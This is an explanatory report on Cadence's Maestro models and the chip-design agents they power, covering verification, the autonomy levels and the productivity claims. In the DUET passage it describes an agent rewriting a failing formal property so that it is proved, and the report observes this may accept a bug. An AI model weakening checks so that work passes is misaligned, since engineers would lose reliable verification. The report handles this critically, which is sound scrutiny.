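# Cadence Maestro: AI models for chip design agents

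## What Cadence announced and how chips are designed

On 26 October 2026 Cadence Design Systems, one of the main makers of chip design software, announced Maestro. Maestro is a set of AI models that Cadence has specialised for designing chips and the electronics around them. The models drive Cadence's design agents, which are programs that operate the company's design tools for an engineer.

The first models were due to reach selected early-access customers in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cadence Introduces Maestro Chip-Design AI With On-Premises Option* (2026). Customers will be able to run the models on their own computers and train them further on their own designs, according to Downing's *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* (2026), published on the day of the event. Most of what is public comes from Cadence's press release, which trade sites reprinted.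 One copy, Design & Reuse's *Cadence Introduces Maestro, a Domain-Specialized AI Model Portfolio*, is dated 28 October, two days after the event. Cadence already used the name in Virtuoso, its long-standing software for analog design, which has an unrelated "maestro view" for simulation set-ups.

Chip design turns a written document into a pattern of silicon and metal through a long series of steps. Different engineers and tools handle each step, and the agents take over parts of that work.

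### One block, from document to factory

A modern chip is too large for one team to design, so companies divide it into blocks. A typical small block is the memory controller, which sits between the processor cores and the DRAM, the separate chips that hold a computer's working data. The controller turns each request from a core into the sequence of commands that the DRAM accepts.

Chip design starts with a specification, a document in ordinary language with tables and diagrams. For example, DRAM stores its bits in rows, and a memory controller has to open a row before reading from it. For DDR4-1600, an older grade of memory, the controller's specification would require a wait of at least 13.75 nanoseconds between the command that opens a row and the command that reads from it. It would also require a refresh command every 7.8 microseconds on average, because the stored charge leaks away.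 No tool can fully check such a document, so colleagues review it, and architects often write a rough software model of the block to find out whether it will be fast enough. Mistakes found at this stage can be fixed by discussing them and revising the text.

A designer then writes the block as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog. RTL code specifies which values the block's registers hold and how those values change at each tick of the clock. The controller's clock ticks 800 million times a second, or once every 1.25 nanoseconds, so the required wait is exactly eleven ticks, and the designer writes a counter that holds back the read command for that long. If the designer mistakenly starts the counter at one instead of zero, the controller waits only ten ticks, or 12.5 nanoseconds, and reads too early. A lint tool inspects the code without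 running it, looking for errors such as a signal that nothing drives or two connected signals of different widths. It doesn't flag the counter, because the code is well formed even though the starting value is wrong.

Engineers find that kind of mistake through verification, which means checking before manufacturing that a design does what its specification says. A second engineer usually does this, working from the specification to avoid repeating the designer's misreading. The verification engineer writes a test plan, which lists the behaviours to try, and a testbench, which is code that surrounds the block, sends it requests and compares its responses with the expected ones. A simulator runs the block and the testbench together. In this case the testbench would contain a model of the DRAM that raises an error whenever a read arrives early. Engineers repeat all the tests after every change,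 which is called regression testing, and they track coverage, the share of the planned situations that the tests have reached.

Simulation can only sample a block's behaviour. A block with a thousand one-bit registers has 2<sup>1000</sup> conceivable states, a number with 302 digits. Most of those states can never occur, but the rest are still too many to test. In formal verification, the engineer instead writes down a property, such as that no read may come fewer than eleven ticks after the command that opened the row, and a tool tries to prove mathematically that no sequence of inputs can violate it. If the property is false, the tool returns a counterexample, in this case an exact sequence of requests that produces the early read. The method suits small blocks with intricate control logic but tends to run out of time or memory on large ones.

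In a release for the Computex trade show, Cadence (2026) said that verification at the chipmaker NVIDIA takes thousands of engineers and billions of compute hours a year, spent on millions of tests. If a compute hour means one processor core working for one hour, a billion of them would keep about 114,000 cores busy all year. Even with that much computing, software simulation is too slow for whole chips, so companies use emulators, cabinets of special hardware that run a design thousands of times faster. If the miscounted tick is caught during verification, fixing it takes a one-line correction and another run of the regression tests.

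Next, a synthesis tool translates the RTL into logic gates, which it picks from a library of ready-made cells that suit the factory's process. The engineer supplies the constraints, which are the clock period and limits on area and power. The tool produces a netlist, a list of cells and the connections between them. A small controller's netlist may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of cells. An equivalence checker then proves that the netlist behaves exactly as the RTL does. A timing analyser adds up the delays along the paths between registers and compares each total with the 1.25 nanoseconds available.

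Neither check would catch the error in the counter. The RTL and the netlist both wait ten ticks, so they match. From here on, the tools mostly compare the design with the previous stage or with the factory's rules, so an error that verification missed stays in the design.

Placement gives each cell a position on the silicon, and routing connects the cells with wires in a stack of metal layers. The physical design engineer draws the floorplan, which shows the block's outline and the positions of its pins and larger components, and chooses the settings the tool uses to do the rest. Suppliers often combine this step with the previous one. For example, Digital Engineering 24/7 described Cadence's Innovus+ as an integrated platform for synthesis and implementation.

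The timing analyser now uses the delays of the real wires instead of estimates. Suppose one path takes 1.31 nanoseconds, which is 0.06 over its budget. The engineer can use a stronger cell, which consumes more power, or move the cells closer together, which may crowd their neighbours. The engineer can also ask the RTL designer to split the path with an extra register, but that changes the block's behaviour by one tick and means it must be verified again. These choices trade off power, performance and area, which chip designers call PPA. Designers judge a tool by its "quality of results", though the industry has no single formula for it. Reaching an acceptable result can take dozens of runs with different settings, each lasting hours or days.

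Signoff is the final set of checks before a chip design goes to the factory. Timing tools repeat their analysis at high and low temperatures, at high and low voltages, and for the fast and slow extremes of the manufacturing process. Design rule checkers confirm that the factory can print every shape in the layout, and another program extracts the circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the netlist. Power analysis checks for places where the supply voltage sags or where the current would wear out a wire. Problems found during signoff are expensive mainly because they delay the whole chip. Each repair disturbs the cells and wires around it, so much of the checking has to be repeated.

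The company then sends the finished layout to the factory, which makes a set of masks, the stencils used to project each layer onto the silicon. For an advanced process the masks cost millions of dollars, and producing the first chips takes months. If nobody has noticed the counter error by now, it will appear in laboratory tests, though probably not at once. Many memory chips tolerate a wait of 12.5 nanoseconds, so the fault may appear only with some of them, or only when they are warm. Engineers can also no longer inspect every signal, as they could in simulation. Careful designers make such delays programmable for this reason, so that a firmware update can fix the chip by changing the value from eleven to twelve. Otherwise the company needs new masks for at least some of the layers and must wait weeks or months more.

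A bug can cost far more once customers have the chips. In 1994, Intel took a $475 million charge over Pentium processors that divided certain numbers incorrectly because a lookup table was missing a handful of entries.

### The companies that make the tools

Electronic design automation (EDA) software carries a design through these steps. Three companies supply most of it: Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which entered the business in 2017 by buying Mentor Graphics. Each covers much of the flow, with different strengths. Siemens's Calibre, for instance, is a standard tool for checking layouts against factory rules. Chipmakers often buy from more than one supplier, so suppliers count it as a win when a customer adopts their tools from end to end. Cadence reported 16 new "full-flow" wins in digital design and signoff for the third quarter of 2026 (*Cadence Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financial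 Results*, Design & Reuse, 2026). Its revenue for the quarter was $1.633 billion, up 22% from a year earlier.

Cadence also sells what it calls system design automation (SDA), software for designing and simulating the package that holds the chip, the circuit board, and whole systems such as a server. Maestro is meant for both kinds of software.

Cadence's customers now extend beyond chip companies. *Cadence says chip design demand is broadening beyond AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that on the earnings call of 26 October, the same day as the Maestro announcement, Cadence pointed to system companies and to newcomers from the space and finance industries that design their own chips. Analysts on the call asked how much of Cadence's growth comes from AI agents and how much from hardware, and whether the company could match the long-term targets that Synopsys had set a month before. Synopsys has its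 own AI project, a model called GPT-Synopsys that it announced with OpenAI on 30 September.

When Cadence introduced an earlier agent in February, it argued that such tools were necessary to keep up with demand for chips and cope with shortages of skilled labour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch* (2026). Cadence has an interest in making that argument because it sells the tools. Still, the design flow does include a lot of work in which an engineer starts a tool, waits, reads a long report, changes a few lines and starts the tool again.

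### Language models, tokens and agents

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by repeatedly predicting and adding the next token, which is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The line of RTL that compares the controller's counter with eleven might be ten or fifteen tokens. Program code, test plans, tool settings and error reports are all text, so the same kind of model can work on nearly every stage of the design flow. Chip layouts are harder because they consist of millions of shapes, and a model usually has to work with them through a tool's reports and commands.

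An agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, runs tools, reads the results and continues. Given the failing test from the memory controller, an agent could read the simulator's log, find the early read, open the RTL, correct the counter's starting value and rerun the regression tests. Reading a 10,000-line log once takes about 100,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens a line, and an agent may repeat this cycle dozens of times before the tests pass. Model providers usually charge by the token, so the number of tokens an agent needs affects the cost of the task.

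Most well-known models are general-purpose. Their developers train them for many subjects, and chip design is a small part of their training data. Cadence's release calls a model of this kind a "foundation model". The most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models. Some developers publish a model's parameters, the numbers set in training, so that others can download and run it themselves. Such models are called open-weight, and one example is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which contributes to the Maestro portfolio.

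Post-training is further training of a model that has already learned from general text, either to specialise it or to change how it behaves. The model can be shown worked examples, such as specifications paired with correct RTL. It can also be trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it makes attempts and is adjusted towards the ones that score well. RL needs a source of scores, and the design flow has unusually many. A simulator reports which tests failed, an equivalence checker returns a proof or a mismatch, and a timing analyser gives a figure in fractions of a nanosecond. Only the specification, at the start of the flow, has no such checker. Suppliers of EDA tools already own many of these checkers, and they are central to Cadence's account of how it trains Maestro.

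### What Cadence has and has not stated

Cadence wrote in its release that the portfolio spans several model sizes and architectures and combines three kinds of component: "domain-specialized post-trained large language models", "trained decision models" and "self-improving agent skills". The first phrase has a settled meaning, but Cadence did not define the other two. Elsewhere in the industry, an agent skill is usually a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. A decision model could be a smaller network that chooses among options such as tool settings. Cadence may mean something else by either term. A diagram that accompanied Downing's article shows Maestro as a separate layer, beneath the agents and above JedAI, Cadence's data platform.

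Cadence's release promises better performance over time through "recursive self-improvement". The phrase could be misunderstood, because writers on AI safety use it for an AI system that redesigns itself to become more capable, then uses the added capability to do so again. Cadence describes a narrower process in which agents produce design work, tools and solvers evaluate it, and the evaluations are used for further training. This process does not require the models to change their own training methods.

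Cadence's two statements about access do not quite match. According to EconoTimes, the first models were still scheduled to arrive during the fourth quarter. In its results statement the same day, reproduced by Design & Reuse, Cadence described Maestro as already launched, "with several customer deployments underway". Both can be true, since the quarter began on 1 October and some early-access customers may have had the models by the 26th. But Cadence did not name these customers or explain what counts as a deployment, which could be anything from a trial on one block to use on a chip intended for manufacture.

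The release, in the copy at Design & Reuse, also quotes two customers on their experience with Cadence's agents and their expectations of the Maestro models. Hisato Yoshida of Socionext said his company is putting one of the agents into its production design environment, and called Maestro "the next step". Garima Sharda of Silicon Labs credited another agent with faster debugging and looked forward to further benefits from the models.

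As EconoTimes noted, Cadence has not said how many models the first release will contain, what they will cost, or when customers outside the early-access group can have them. The number of models matters because chip design involves such varied tasks. A model that writes testbenches well is not necessarily good at floorplanning, so a first release with one or two models would probably cover only part of the path from specification to signoff. The price matters because Cadence says its models need as little as a fifth of the tokens that a general-purpose model uses. Even at a fifth of the tokens, a customer saves money only if each token costs less than five times as much, and customers who run the models on premises must also pay for the computers.

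## The agents that use the models

Cadence's design agents predate Maestro. It launched the first, ChipStack, on 10 February 2026, and customers could run it on language models from other companies, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron or OpenAI's GPT. Maestro supplies the same agents with models that Cadence has trained for their work, so how much Maestro can improve the agents depends on what they use a language model for.

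### Agents, chat assistants and optimisers

A design agent consists of a language model, a set of design tools, and a controlling program that connects the two. The program gives the model a goal and some files. The model generates text that includes a command, for example to start a simulation. The program runs the command, adds the tool's output to the text and returns everything to the model, which generates the next command. This loop repeats until a condition is met, such as every test passing, or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

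A chat assistant can use the same language model without the loop. An engineer pastes in a timing report, and the assistant explains it or writes a script. The engineer then decides whether to run the script, runs it and reads the result.

Cadence Cerebrus, which dates from 2021, runs in a loop but doesn't use a language model. The engineer sets the PPA goals and specifies which tool settings may vary. Cerebrus runs the physical design tools many times, scores each result and uses reinforcement learning to pick the next settings to try. Freund (2026) put the typical productivity gain in this kind of search at threefold in *Cadence Brings Chip Verification to the Next Level with AI Agents*, an analyst's paper that Cadence sponsored.

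To fix the memory controller path that was slightly too slow for its clock, an optimiser can try fifty combinations of settings overnight and may find one that makes the path fast enough. It can't read the specification or rewrite the RTL. A chat assistant could suggest splitting the path with an extra register. An agent could make that edit, rerun the verification tests to see what the extra clock cycle broke, and run synthesis again. Agents can also use optimisers as tools.

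Cadence's product names blur these distinctions. In *Understanding Agentic AI and Its Future in Autonomous Design* (2025), Cadence listed Cerebrus AI Studio, a later product built on Cerebrus, both as optimisation software and as an example of agents working together.

### One verification job in ChipStack

Cadence began with verification because it takes so much of engineers' time. ChipStack is a group of agents for tasks such as designing blocks, verifying them, integrating them into a chip and debugging. Two Cadence managers described a typical verification job in SiliconANGLE's *Cadence announces ChipStack ‘Super Agent’ system for chip design and verification* (2026). The memory controller with the miscounted tick can illustrate such a job, though its details are hypothetical.

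The engineer first gives ChipStack the documents that describe the block: the specification, drawings, lists of pins and any existing code. ChipStack uses them to build what Cadence calls a Mental Model. Cadence's *Reimagining Chip Design* (2026) describes it as a knowledge graph, a store of facts and the links between them. It is not a neural network, despite its name. For the controller, the graph might hold the command that opens a row, the command that reads from it, and a link recording that they must be at least 13.75 nanoseconds apart. According to Freund, an agent first works out the design's hierarchy, connections and parameters, then reasons about how the parts relate.

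The agents consult the Mental Model so that they don't have to rely on what a language model happens to produce. Kartik Hegde, who leads the ChipStack work at Cadence, called the Mental Model "the source of truth" for the agents in an interview with Benson for *Cadence Unwraps Agentic AI Super Agent for Chip Design and Verification* (2026). He said it was a key part of how Cadence had dealt with hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently.

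Freund said test correctness rose from 42% with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, to about 83% with the Mental Model. It is unclear whether the 42% is the share of tests that were correct or an improvement over something earlier, and the article doesn't describe the designs or give the number of tests. If the figures are shares of correct tests, which is the more natural reading, about one test in six was still wrong with the Mental Model.

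The Mental Model can contain errors. Hegde said that it can take in SystemVerilog code as well as specifications. If the controller's code counts ten ticks and its specification implies eleven, Cadence has not explained publicly how the software resolves the conflict. Design teams usually have different people write the RTL and the testbench. When ChipStack writes both from one Mental Model, a misread requirement could produce a wrong design and a test that passes it. Engineers therefore have good reason to check the Mental Model before any other step, and Cadence's managers told SiliconANGLE that engineers can verify it and ask it questions at that point.

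ChipStack next writes a test plan and a testbench. For the controller, the plan would include a read immediately after a row opens and a refresh that comes due during a run of reads. The engineer can add missing situations. Freund warned that agents handle familiar patterns well but may miss rare cases absent from past designs, so an experienced engineer's additions may matter more than corrections to existing tests.

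The agents then run the tests in Xcelium, Cadence's simulator, and can try to prove properties with Jasper, its formal verification tool. Language models learn little about the detailed behaviour of such tools from public text, so Cadence supplies that knowledge in instruction files, called Native Skills, that explain how to use each tool and interpret its logs.

In the controller's case, the simulator's log would include the time of the early read but not its cause, so the agent would check the waveforms, which record each signal's value over time. The waveforms would show that the counter started at the wrong value.

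Finding the cause of a failure is often hard because the mistake may lie in the design, the test or someone's reading of the specification. In *DUET*, Smith, Adhikary and colleagues showed how an agent can do it. All of them had worked at ChipStack, and most moved to Cadence with it. They gave an agent ten properties to prove about a simple arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several requesters may use a shared resource. One property required the arbiter to grant access in every clock cycle only to requesters asking for it.

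Jasper found a counterexample. The agent wrote a small simulation to replay it and saw that a requester still had its grant just after dropping its request. It concluded that the arbiter's grants follow the previous cycle's requests and rewrote the property to match. Jasper then proved the new version. When the agent could run experiments like this, it got six of the ten properties proved, compared with three when it had only Jasper's reports. The test covered one small design, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

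The agent had changed the property, not the design. That was right if the specification allows a grant to lag by one cycle. If it requires a grant to end together with the request, then the first property was correct and the agent had rewritten it to accept a bug. Counting proved properties doesn't distinguish these cases. In practice the engineer has to decide, because the decision requires knowing the intended behaviour.

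*DUET* (2025), the paper on the same work, adds that the agents relied mostly on simulation and seldom used formal tools to explore a design. Smith and colleagues thought this was probably because language models have seen more simulation code in training. A model trained on runs of Cadence's own tools might choose among them differently, which is one plausible benefit of specialisation.

Once the agent has found a cause, it proposes a fix. In the controller, the fix is a single changed line, which the agent would show the engineer after rerunning the tests. Cadence told SiliconANGLE that the engineer is involved at every stage and directs the agent as a senior engineer would direct a junior one. Freund wrote that users still have to confirm that generated RTL, properties and tests match the intent of the specification. Any measure of productivity should include the time this review takes.

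### The Super Agents and their areas

Cadence calls each set of agents for one area of design an AI Super Agent. It bought the start-up ChipStack in November 2025 and has since added products for most of the design steps from specification to circuit board.

| Product | Area | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| ChipStack | RTL design and verification | February 2026 |
| ViraStack | Analog design and verification | April 2026 |
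| InnoStack | Digital physical design, from synthesis to signoff | April 2026 |
| AgentStack | Coordination of the Super Agents | April 2026 |
| AuraStack | Circuit boards and advanced packages | July 2026 |
| New agent within ChipStack | RTL generation and early PPA optimisation | September 2026 |

ViraStack works on analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages. A memory controller needs them to send signals to the DRAM. ViraStack draws schematics, writes testbenches, adjusts circuits and moves layouts to newer manufacturing processes. Many companies have large libraries of analog circuits made with Cadence's Virtuoso software, and Cadence said ViraStack can search these libraries for proven designs to adapt.

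InnoStack takes over when the RTL is ready. It varies constraints and floorplans, runs many experiments in parallel and makes the late repairs that signoff requires. In April, Cadence described ViraStack and InnoStack as in early use with development partners, while customers could already deploy ChipStack.

AuraStack extended the range beyond the chip to circuit boards and packages. It runs on Allegro AI Studio, part of Cadence's software for designing them. Hsiao (2026), in *Cadence launches agentic AI platform for PCB and package design*, reported the launch on 16 July. Cadence claimed up to 15 times higher productivity and up to twice the speed to market. The second figure is much lower because making an engineer's tasks faster shortens a whole project by far less. Futurum's *Cadence AuraStack Extends Agentic Leadership Toward Advanced Packaging Design* described the launch as a response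 to Synopsys in multiphysics, where the analysts thought Cadence had fallen behind. Multiphysics is the joint simulation of effects such as heat, voltage and mechanical stress.

In September, Cadence added a new agent to ChipStack, according to Design & Reuse's *Cadence Expands ChipStack AI Super Agent with a New Agent*. ChipStack could already write RTL in February. The new agent combines RTL writing with work on PPA before physical design begins, when the structure of a block is still easy to change.

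The Maestro release names four Super Agents: AuraStack, ChipStack, InnoStack and ViraStack. The diagram published with Downing's article shows five, beneath AgentStack. The release introduces its four with "including", so the two don't contradict each other, but Cadence has not clearly identified the fifth. The best clue is that the topic tags on Cadence's April article include "3DStack" and "SystemStack" next to the names of the announced products.

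Both tags would fit Cadence's plans. The company said in April that AgentStack would extend to 3D-IC design (chips stacked on top of each other) and to the analysis of whole systems. Burke and Currier (2026) reported in *CadenceLIVE 2026*, from Cadence's user conference that month, that agents for 3D-IC design and multiphysics signoff were on its roadmap but still needed design work and testing with customers. One of the tags may also have been a working name for AuraStack, which would leave the other as the fifth Super Agent. Cadence does not appear to have launched a product under either name.

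### Five levels of autonomy

In May 2025, Cadence (2025) set out five levels of AI in chip design. Level 1 is optimisation AI such as Cerebrus. Level 2 adds language models that answer questions and write scripts. At Level 3, an agent can plan a task, carry it out and evaluate the result, for instance by writing SystemVerilog and checking it with Jasper. Level 4 connects several agents across several tools. In Cadence's example, some agents divide part of a chip into blocks and assign the pins, others implement the blocks in parallel, and the rest fit them together.

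In 2025, Cadence defined Level 5, autonomy, as the point at which a single designer could build an entire system-on-chip, a chip that combines processors, memory controllers and other blocks, with very little intervention. Cadence compared its scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. The standards body SAE International maintains those levels, but Cadence wrote its own and decides when a product has reached one. Cadence's first two levels also describe kinds of software more than degrees of independence.

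A year later, at the Computex trade show, Cadence announced that ChipStack had reached Level 5. Cadence's *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) describes a system that takes a design from specification through verification with minimal human intervention. It chooses its own next steps, fixes bugs in the RTL and refers important design decisions to engineers, who can follow its progress in Slack. People still oversee the work and give final signoff. The system has considerable independence, but its job is narrower than the one in the 2025 definition. The Level 5 announcement did not cover analog circuits or physical design, and one designer still could not use the system to produce a whole chip.

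Cadence said in the announcement that NVIDIA's engineers would use ChipStack to run hundreds of simulations each, making RTL validation more than 40 times faster and cutting a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day. These figures are consistent if the five weeks are counted day and night, since 840 hours divided by 40 is 21 hours. Much of the saving would presumably come from failed tests no longer waiting for a person, because agents work through nights and weekends.

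Cadence put the claim about NVIDIA's engineers in the future tense and expected early-access customers to get the Level 5 features in the second half of 2026. It did not say which blocks the estimate covered or how many bugs the faster and slower loops each found. NVIDIA has described itself as the first customer to verify its chips autonomously with ChipStack. It also has a commercial interest in the product, because it supplies the Nemotron models and OpenShell, the software that restricts what the agents can access.

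Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, found that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens mean different things by "autonomous", and that older tools still check the work of all their agents. This is true at every level on Cadence's scale. An agent can decide to run an equivalence check, for example, but the checker determines whether the netlist matches.

### The tenfold productivity claim

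When Cadence launched ChipStack, it claimed "up to 10X productivity improvements" in coding designs and testbenches, writing test plans, managing regression tests, and finding and fixing bugs. In April, Cadence (2026) wrote that deployments at more than ten leading customers had already shown gains of up to 10X in design and verification tasks. Benson had given the same customer count in February, so it does not show whether adoption grew in between.

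The launch release quoted three customers on their results or evaluations. Altera, which makes programmable chips, said that ChipStack had cut its verification effort about tenfold "in some areas". Tenstorrent, which designs processors, reported that verification time fell by up to a factor of four in a three-month evaluation of formal verification on three blocks. Qualcomm was still evaluating the product and called early results encouraging but gave no number.

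Tenstorrent's statement is the most informative of these because it gives the kind of work, the number of blocks and the length of the trial. Its figure is less than half the headline figure. "Up to" means that ten is the best result, and Cadence has not published an average or a range for its customers. People tend to drop the qualifier when they repeat the claim. Benson, for example, wrote that the product delivers a tenfold increase.

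Cadence also hasn't said how it measures productivity. It could mean engineers' hours, elapsed days or the number of tests written per week. An agent that works overnight could greatly reduce elapsed days while barely changing engineers' hours. The gain also depends on the starting point, since a team that writes every testbench by hand has more to gain than one that already generates most of them with scripts. The measure may or may not include the hours engineers spend reviewing an agent's work.

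Even a true tenfold speed-up on some tasks would speed up a whole project by much less. If those tasks take up half of a team's time, they would shrink to 5% of the original total. The other half would be unchanged, so the project would take 55% of its original time, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

Speed is also no measure of quality, because a testbench that an agent writes in an hour may miss bugs that one written more slowly would have caught. Hegde told Burke and Currier that Cadence assesses its agents internally by whether their tests make valid assumptions about the design, whether the tests exercise every feature, and how often they catch deliberately inserted bugs. Cadence did not publish results from these assessments with the tenfold claim.

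*DVBench* (2026), an academic benchmark, takes a similar approach. It tests agents that build verification environments in UVM, the framework that most of the industry uses for testbenches. The agents work in isolated containers, where they can edit files, run simulations and revise their work. The benchmark measures coverage, then applies mutation testing, which plants plausible defects in the design and checks whether the testbench detects them. It also compares the agent's predictions of how the hardware should behave with those of an independent reference model, using sequences that the agent did not write.

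Coverage alone isn't enough. A testbench for the memory controller could reach full coverage by opening and reading every row without ever checking the time between the two commands. Mutation testing would expose this gap because every test would still pass after the wait was changed from eleven ticks to ten. A productivity figure would mean much more if it came with the shares of planted bugs that the agent and the engineers it was compared with each caught.

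### From AgentStack down to the hardware

The diagram in Downing's article has AgentStack at the top, above the five Super Agents. Maestro is below the agents, JedAI is below Maestro, and the computers, in the cloud or on the customer's premises, are at the bottom.

AgentStack, which Cadence calls a head agent, gives engineers one text interface for all the Super Agents. If an engineer asked it to get the revised memory controller ready for signoff, it would assign the verification to ChipStack and the physical design to InnoStack. AgentStack also lets the agents share knowledge and skills, so ChipStack could pass InnoStack the requirement that the read delay stay at eleven ticks.

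Cadence says each Super Agent divides its part of the work into tasks for sub-agents, which pass single steps to tool agents that run the design tools. In ChipStack, a sub-agent might take on one failing test, and a tool agent might only start Xcelium with the right options and collect the log.

Agents at any of these levels may need a language model to break up a task, write code or interpret a log. According to the release at Design & Reuse, the Super Agents combine Maestro with frontier and open-weight models, which contribute general language, reasoning and image capabilities. An agent could therefore use a frontier model to interpret an ambiguous paragraph in the specification and a smaller Maestro model to read routine simulation logs. Cadence hasn't published how the agents choose between models or how much of the work it expects Maestro to handle.

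JedAI holds the data that designs and tools produce, and can run on a customer's machines, in the cloud or across both. The bottom layer has to support both simulators and layout tools, which have traditionally run on large numbers of ordinary processor cores, and language models, which usually need GPUs or other AI chips. In the ChipStack trial, Tenstorrent ran the agent's language model on AI hardware it designed.

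## What makes a model specialised for chip design

Cadence's agents can already run on general-purpose models, so Maestro is worth having only if its models do some design work better or more cheaply. Companies use "specialised" to describe anything from a model given a page of instructions to one retrained on millions of examples.

### Four ways to specialise a model

Suppose an engineer asks a model to write the memory controller's counter in Verilog, and the specification calls for a synchronous reset. A reset signal returns a circuit to a known starting state. A synchronous reset does this at the next clock tick, while an asynchronous one does it immediately. The two can differ by only a few words of code. A block that begins `always @(posedge clk)` responds only to the clock, while `always @(posedge clk or posedge reset)` also responds directly to the reset. Both versions compile and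 count to eleven, so a model that has seen little Verilog could easily write the wrong one.

The cheapest remedy is to add instructions or retrieved documents to the prompt, such as a page from the company's coding guide or a rule that a synchronous reset must not appear in the opening line. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the software must resend the text with every request, and the customer pays for those tokens each time.

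In *VeriInteresting* (2026), Collini, Hennessee and colleagues tested how much instructions can improve a model's performance. They used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best on sample problems. For one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B, GEPA produced a long prompt that included the rule about synchronous resets. The model did about as well with a simpler, unoptimised prompt. Collini and colleagues concluded that a prompt can't supply hardware knowledge that the model lacks.

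Continued training on domain text does change the parameters. The developer resumes the model's original training, in which it predicts the next token, but on Verilog files, tool manuals and design documents. The model learns the field's vocabulary and common patterns, but it doesn't get better at following requests. If most of the Verilog files used asynchronous resets, the model would become more likely to write one for the counter, whatever the engineer had asked for.

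In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. For example, many pairs with "synchronous reset" in the request and a block triggered only by the clock in the answer would teach the model to connect the two. The model also learns the form of the answers, such as whether an explanation comes before the code, and it learns mistakes in the examples just as readily.

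Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts but no reference answers, so what the model can learn depends on the tests. The asynchronous version would fail a testbench that triggers the reset in the middle of a count. Both versions would probably score the same on a testbench that resets the block only once, at the start.

NVIDIA's 2023 ChipNeMo project combined several of these methods. Its researchers continued training Llama 2 models on the company's internal design documents and code, fine-tuned them on worked examples, and added document retrieval. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) credits ChipNeMo and two early models trained on Verilog, VeriGen and RTLCoder, with establishing the value of training on hardware data. The underlying models are now several generations old.

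More recent work suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have different effects. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorted the errors of 19 models on 156 Verilog problems by the stage at which they appeared. Supervised fine-tuning mainly taught models to write code that compiles, and their misunderstandings then showed up as failed functional tests. Reinforcement learning strengthened abilities the models already had. The study concluded that a model's original training largely sets the limit on how well it can write RTL. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so an agent might get past some of those limits. Still, the result suggests that Cadence's choice of base models could matter as much as its own training.

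### The three parts of the portfolio

Cadence's description mentions "post-trained large language models", which most likely means that Cadence took existing models and specialised them with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copy of its press release at Design & Reuse fits that reading, since it mentions "curated engineering datasets" and feedback from design tools. Cadence may also have continued the models' training on its manuals and support records.

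Cadence hasn't said which base models it used, how large they are, what methods it applied to each, or where the datasets came from. One possible source is the ready-made blocks, including memory controllers, that Cadence sells for customers to build into their chips. These blocks come with professional RTL and verification material of a kind that is rarely public.

The phrase "trained decision models" is less clear. It probably means small networks that choose among options, which could include more than tool settings. One could take the state of an agent's task as input and choose whether the agent should run a simulation, try a formal proof or ask the engineer. A small network can make such a choice in a fraction of the time a language model needs to write out its reasoning.

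NVIDIA has since used the term in a similar way. On 1 December 2026, five weeks after the Maestro announcement, it announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an open model that makes quick choices for agents and reduces the computing they need. Cadence has not linked its decision models to this one, and it hasn't disclosed what they take as input, what they choose between or how it trained them.

"Self-improving agent skills" are probably not models. They could be instruction files, like ChipStack's Native Skills, that an agent revises after seeing what worked. For example, an agent that lost an hour by running Jasper with an unsuitable setting could add a warning for the next run. On this reading, skills belong with instructions and retrieved documents, and they would work with any language model that can follow them.

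In the experiment with GEPA, automatic revision changed the prompts' length but didn't make them more effective, which is a reason for caution. But the experiment tested writing small Verilog modules in one attempt, and notes on operating a complicated tool may be more useful. Cadence hasn't explained what triggers a revision, whether a person approves it, or whether a lesson from one customer's project can reach another customer.

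### Nemotron and the choice of model

Nemotron is one of the models in the portfolio, according to EconoTimes. Tim Costa of NVIDIA said in Cadence's release that the collaboration brings Nemotron to "Maestro's domain-specialized models". This probably means that Cadence post-trained at least one Nemotron model and offers the result as part of Maestro, but the release doesn't rule out an unmodified Nemotron model. The relationship predates Maestro, as a March 2025 release on Business Wire listed uses for NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron reasoning model in Cadence's assistants, verification agents and design agents.

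Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, already has some specialised training for chip design because NVIDIA trained it partly on RTL tasks. NVIDIA collected good designs from public code repositories and used other language models to write matching specifications, which gave pairs for supervised training. For editing tasks, it simplified a design and set the task of restoring the missing feature. For debugging tasks, it inserted realistic errors, such as a wrong transition between states, and described the symptoms. It then filtered out samples that had syntax errors, overlapped with benchmarks, or contained code that didn't match the specification. A Maestro model built on Nemotron 3 Ultra would inherit this training, so outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of the model's skill came from Cadence.

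Cadence distinguishes Maestro from the frontier and open-weight models its agents also use, but the categories overlap. In its February launch text for ChipStack, reproduced in GamesBeat's *Cadence unleashes ChipStack AI Super Agent for chip design*, Cadence listed Nemotron among the "frontier models". Nemotron is also open-weight and is now part of Maestro.

Cadence could assign each kind of task to a fixed model, have a decision model pick one for each task, or have the agent try a small model first and turn to a frontier model only when the result fails a check. If the small model costs a tenth as much and succeeds four times out of five, the last approach costs about 30% as much as always using the frontier model. It depends on a reliable check, such as a simulator that can reject a faulty counter. No tool can reject a test plan that leaves out an important case.

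Published agents also divide work by role. ACE-RTL, the agent that NVIDIA used to evaluate Nemotron 3 Ultra, has a generator that writes the RTL, a reflector that analyses failed simulations, and a coordinator that selects which parts of the history to keep. An earlier version used a specialised 32-billion-parameter model as the generator. A similar split would suit Maestro, because writing RTL is the most specialised of the three jobs and the other two rely more on general reasoning.

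### How researchers measure skill in Verilog

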